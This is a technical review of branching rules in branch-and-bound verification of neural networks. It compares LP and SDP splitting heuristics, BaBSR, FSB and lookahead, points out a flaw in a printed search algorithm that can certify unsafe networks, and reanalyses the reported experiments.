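1. Run the network on the nominal input x̄ and record the layer's outputs.
2. Find the neuron with the largest output and the one with the second largest.
3. Give the largest a coefficient of −1, the runner-up a coefficient of 1, and all the others 0.
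4. Compute the simplified score with these coefficients.

The rule treats the layer as if it were a classifier's output and tests whether the runner-up neuron could overtake the winner. But only a neuron with a positive coefficient can get a nonzero score, and only the runner-up has one. In a layer of 100 neurons, the other 99 always tie at zero.

Suppose a layer's outputs at x̄ are 3, 2.5, 0.4 and 0. The rule can only select the second neuron. If its preactivation bounds are 1.5 and 3.5, that neuron is stable and also scores zero, while the third neuron may be unstable and cause most of the error. This is probably common for small boxes, since a neuron with a large output at the centre tends to stay on throughout the box.

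Repeated splitting makes the ties worse. The nominal input stays the same, so the runner-up in each layer does too. Once a branch has split on all the runners-up, every score is zero and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. In a six-layer network, this happens after at most six splits.

### The SDP rule

For the SDP, Anderson and colleagues split the range of one input in half. In Theorem 20, they choose the input that can take the largest absolute value, q, because their bound on the SDP error is roughly proportional to q.

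If one input ranges from 0 to 4 and another from −1 to 1, the rule halves the first, giving the ranges 0 to 2 and 2 to 4. On the first part q falls from 4 to 2, but on the second it is still 4. A partition's value is the largest over its parts, so the overall bound hasn't improved. Further cuts don't help, because some part always contains inputs with a first coordinate of 4.

The theorem states that only one part improves, but it doesn't account for ties. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, halving either one leaves the other's limit at 1, so q doesn't fall on either part. The theorem also excludes ranges centred on 0, such as those in the two-neuron example. There, only halving x₂ lowers the SDP value, but the rule doesn't distinguish between the two inputs.

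On a photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, the rule selects the brightest pixel, whatever weights the network gives it. Inverting the image and adjusting the weights to match would leave the problem unchanged, but the rule would then select the pixel that was originally darkest. The bound on the rank-1 gap is a more sensible guide because it depends on the widths of the ranges, and halving a range lowers the bound on both halves. However, it still ignores the weights, and all inputs in an ordinary box have the same width, so the bound doesn't favour any of them.

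### Trying a split before making it

Strong branching avoids these guesses by trying every candidate. With 500 unstable neurons, this takes 1,000 LPs for a single split, and the verifier must repeat this for every part it splits later. Most practical rules are designed to make similar choices with much less computation.

BaBSR, the score of Bunel and colleagues, reuses the backward pass of bound propagation. When this pass reaches a neuron, it has already computed the coefficient a that multiplies the neuron's output. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the bound is a sum of the neurons' contributions, so the verifier can estimate the effect of splitting a neuron from that neuron's terms alone.

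When the coefficient a is positive, the estimate is a times the gap between the triangle's upper line and the ReLU at v = b, where b is the neuron's constant term. If the bounds are −1 and 3 and b is 1, the upper line is at 1.5 and the ReLU is at 1, so the estimate is 0.5a. If b is 0, the estimate is 0.75a, where 0.75 is the full height of the triangle. The estimate ignores how a change in the line's slope affects earlier layers.

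For a network with one hidden layer and no constant terms, a equals c and this is exactly the simplified score of Anderson and colleagues. The two rules differ far more in deep networks, where BaBSR computes its coefficients from the actual objective, while Algorithm 1 computes them from a ranking of the layer's outputs.

Filtered smart branching (FSB) adds a trial to the quick score. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) introduced it, and it works in three steps:

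1. Use quick scores to pick the most promising neurons in each layer.
2. For each of them, split and compute a fast bound on both parts.
3. Choose the neuron by these bounds, favouring splits that improve both parts over splits that improve only one.

The previous example shows why the last step matters. With tight bounds recomputed on each part, the LP values are:

| Split on | Quick score | Value with neuron on | Value with neuron off |
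|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = ReLU(x) | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| z₂ = ReLU(y), coefficient 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| z₃ = ReLU(y), coefficient −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Splitting on z₁ gives the largest improvement on any one part, 2 points, but leaves the other part as hard as the original problem. Splitting on z₂ improves each part by only 0.5 points, but that is enough to complete the verification. Splitting on z₃ works just as well, because it also fixes the sign of y. However, its quick score is zero, so FSB would find it only if it passed the filter.

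### Looking two splits ahead

Testing one split at a time still misses pairs of splits that help only when made together. *Lookahead* rules try a split, then a second split on each side, and score the first by the result of both. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes FSB as a lookahead of depth one and tests depth two. The deeper lookahead is used only in the first five levels of the search tree, where a poor choice affects the most subproblems, and the verifier then returns to its usual rule.

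One of their scores counts the neurons that become stable. If a split makes a neurons stable on one side and b on the other, its score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that fixes 9 neurons on one side and 1 on the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8, while a split that fixes 5 on each side scores 25/11, or about 2.3. For a lookahead of depth two, the verifier applies the same formula to the scores of the two sides.

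In the two-neuron example, a depth-two lookahead that measures the LP value finds that the two splits together remove the error. It also solves an example from the section on NP-hardness, in which the sets were {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5} and the verifier could split on two neurons. After a trial split on one of the large sets, splitting on the other gains 3/16, while splitting on both small sets gains only 2/16.

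But adding a third copy defeats a depth-two lookahead. Take three copies of {1, 2, 3, 4} along with {5}, {6} and {7}, and let the verifier make three splits. Splitting on all three copies gains 4/16, while splitting on the three small sets gains 3/16. Splitting on only two copies gains nothing, so a depth-two lookahead starts with a small set and no longer has enough splits for all three copies. Larger examples of the same kind defeat deeper lookaheads.

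Davis and colleagues added lookahead to two verifiers. In Marabou, the benefit varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Queries | Number | BaBSR | With lookahead | Pseudo-impact | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns (NAP) | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| Computer systems (NN4Sys) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, four networks | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |

The table shows the number of queries solved within 30 minutes. Pseudo-impact is Marabou's rule, which estimates how much each ReLU affects the total violation of the network's constraints. The increase from 30 to 47 is 57%, but the gain on MNIST is under 2%. Lookahead takes more time than it saves on easy queries. One NAP query went from 0.22 seconds to 2.48. On a hard NN4Sys query, the time fell from 538 seconds to 66, 7 of which were spent on lookahead.

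The α,β-CROWN experiments compared lookahead with FSB, which was still that verifier's best rule in July 2026. On six image classifiers, FSB settled 411 of the safe queries that needed splitting, and lookahead settled 413. Lookahead's average speedup on each network was between 15% and 24%. Using lookahead for only the first split also settled 413, so the first choice seems to account for much of the benefit.

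Trial splits can also produce facts that hold for the whole problem. If a neuron is on in both parts of a trial split, it is on everywhere, so the verifier never has to split on it. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they call it unsound because tightening some bounds can loosen others. This seems too strict, because a bound that is valid on both parts is valid on their union, and the verifier can keep the old bound if that is tighter.

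### Learned rules and other ways to save splits

A rule can also be learned from earlier searches. Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. The 2021 paper on FSB found its own rule, which needs no training, strongly competitive with theirs. Davis and colleagues add that learned rules are usually tied to the kind of problem they were trained on, though such a rule could still be used to shortlist splits for a lookahead.

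*Learning to Split* trains its rule by reinforcement learning, rewarding choices according to how the search turns out. In its toy example, one split contradicts the property on one side, so that side needs no further work. The alternative only establishes that x₁ ≤ x₂ on one side and x₁ ≥ x₂ on the other, so both sides remain open. A reward based on the whole search can in principle distinguish these splits even when their immediate bounds look similar.

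*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* adapts BaBSR to properties that compare two runs of the same network. The adapted rule estimates how much splitting on a neuron's difference between the two runs would improve the bound on the output difference.

Other recent methods do not change the splitting rule. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* works with any rule for selecting neurons and changes the order in which the verifier visits the parts. A good order can help the verifier find a counterexample sooner, but on a safe network it still has to prove every part safe.

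Two further methods are meant to make each split more effective, and Chiu and colleagues list both among the ways to tighten bound propagation. Branch-and-bound inferred cuts add inequalities derived from the search. *Clip-and-Verify* uses linear constraints to shrink the domain of a subproblem. For example, if two inputs each lie between −1 and 1 and a split adds the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, neither input can be negative, so the box shrinks to a quarter of its area. Chiu and colleagues note that such methods usually become less effective as the input set grows.

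### Certified percentages on small networks

Anderson and colleagues compared their LP rule with FSB on classifiers with one hidden layer, trained on three datasets: breast cancer diagnoses (30 inputs), MNIST (784) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). For each network they used 15 nominal inputs and varied the box size and the number of splits.

Their rule certified at least as many inputs as FSB at every setting. The largest gains were about 10 percentage points on the breast cancer data and 20 on each of the image datasets. But with 15 inputs, a gain of 20 points means three more inputs certified. They also ran the SDP with its own splitting rule on the breast cancer data, and it certified up to about 20 points more than either LP method.

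The gain over FSB is surprising because, on a network with one hidden layer, the quick score FSB uses to make its shortlist differs from the paper's score only in the constant terms, and FSB then tests its shortlist by computing bounds. Results on three inputs are weak evidence about which rule is better in general, and the search procedure also has a problem.

### An error in the printed search procedure

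The paper says that Algorithm 2 produced its simulation results. As printed, the algorithm repeats these steps for a fixed number of splits:

1. Split the current input set into two parts.
2. Compute the relaxation's value on each.
3. Keep the part with the larger value as the new input set.
4. Record "certified" if both values are at most zero, and "not certified" otherwise.

The algorithm returns the last recorded answer and never re-examines the part with the smaller value, even if that value is positive. It can therefore certify an unsafe network.

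Here is a case where it does. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

5ReLU(−x) − 4ReLU(−x) + 3ReLU(2x − 1) − 3ReLU(2x − 1) − ½,

with four separate neurons. This simplifies to ReLU(−x) − ½, which is ½ at x = −1, so the network is unsafe. With the simplified score and tight bounds, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Step | Part | LP value | What happens to the part |
|---|---|---|---|
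| First split, at x = 0 | x ≤ 0 | ½ | dropped |
| | x ≥ 0 | 1 | kept |
| Second split, at x = ½ | 0 ≤ x ≤ ½ | −½ | safe |
| | ½ ≤ x ≤ 1 | −½ | safe |

The first neuron scores 5 × ½ = 2.5 and the third 3 × ¾ = 2.25, so the first split is at 0. On the right-hand part, the third and fourth neurons are unstable and the LP doesn't capture their cancellation, which raises the LP's value to 1. The algorithm follows that part, the second split removes the error, and the algorithm returns "certified" even though the part it dropped contains the unsafe input.

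A correct search keeps a list of all unsettled parts and certifies the network only when the list is empty.

The printed version may just be a careless summary of correct code. If the code has the same error, the certified percentages on all three datasets are unreliable for both the LP and the SDP wherever the search made more than one split. Results after a single split would still be valid, because the first step checks both parts. The error could only make the percentages too high. It could also distort the comparison with FSB, because choosing splits that improve both parts helps little if the search ignores one of them.

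Neither the theorems nor the remaining experiments depend on Algorithm 2. Those experiments either make one split and report the larger value or use the search built into α,β-CROWN.

### One split on wider and deeper networks

To see how the effect of a split changes with the number of inputs, Anderson and colleagues generated random networks with 100 hidden neurons and five outputs. They used one network for each size and type of weights. The table shows by how much one split lowered the value:

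| Inputs | LP, normal weights | LP, uniform weights | SDP, normal weights | SDP, uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.10% | 8.31% | 11.85% | 3.44% |
| 10 | 6.07% | 0.00% | 1.98% | 5.47% |
| 20 | 5.68% | 0.86% | 0.02% | 1.06% |
| 40 | 1.16% | 5.71% | 0.49% | 0.74% |
| 80 | 5.98% | 7.14% | 0.02% | 0.84% |
| 100 | 0.42% | 3.37% | 0.03% | 0.51% |

They describe the LP's improvement as fairly constant, between 5% and 10%. Only seven of the twelve figures are in that range, and the other five are below 4%. Each setting has only one network, so the differences may be due to chance. The decline for the SDP, mentioned earlier, is clearer.

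They therefore recommend the split LP for shallow, wide networks, because the SDP takes longer to solve. But in their test with 100 inputs and normal weights, the SDP gave a much tighter bound, 384 without any split, compared with 2,176 for the LP after splitting. The SDP took 5 seconds and the two LPs about 2. The SDP is the better choice for networks of this size, and the recommendation makes sense only once the SDP becomes too large to solve.

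The results for depth led them to recommend the split SDP for deep, narrow networks. On networks with three to six hidden layers, one split still lowered the SDP value by 5% to 11% but barely changed the LP value.

Algorithm 1 chose those LP splits, so the result may be partly due to its selection rule. The rule considers at most one candidate per layer, so it could easily have missed a useful neuron or chosen a stable one. Strong branching, which tries every neuron, would have shown whether the rule affected the result. The network with three hidden layers has 30 hidden neurons and each LP took about 0.6 seconds, so this test would have taken less than a minute.

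### Large networks

For the last experiment, Anderson and colleagues put Algorithm 1 into α,β-CROWN and compared it with a variant of FSB on two deep CIFAR-10 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Certified, Algorithm 1 | Certified, FSB variant | Average time, Algorithm 1 | Average time, FSB variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar10_resnet | 30 of 56 | 30 of 56 | 57.0 s | 53.1 s |
| cifar2020 | 60 of 72 | 61 of 72 | 28.4 s | 33.1 s |

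They call the two rules comparable, and the totals are similar. But α,β-CROWN first tries an attack and then a bound without splitting, so queries settled before splitting don't test the splitting rule. On a similar residual network, Davis and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN with FSB settled 59 of 72 queries, and only 19 of those were safe queries that needed a split. If the proportions were similar here, the totals would be close for almost any reasonable rule, including one that gives most neurons the same score.
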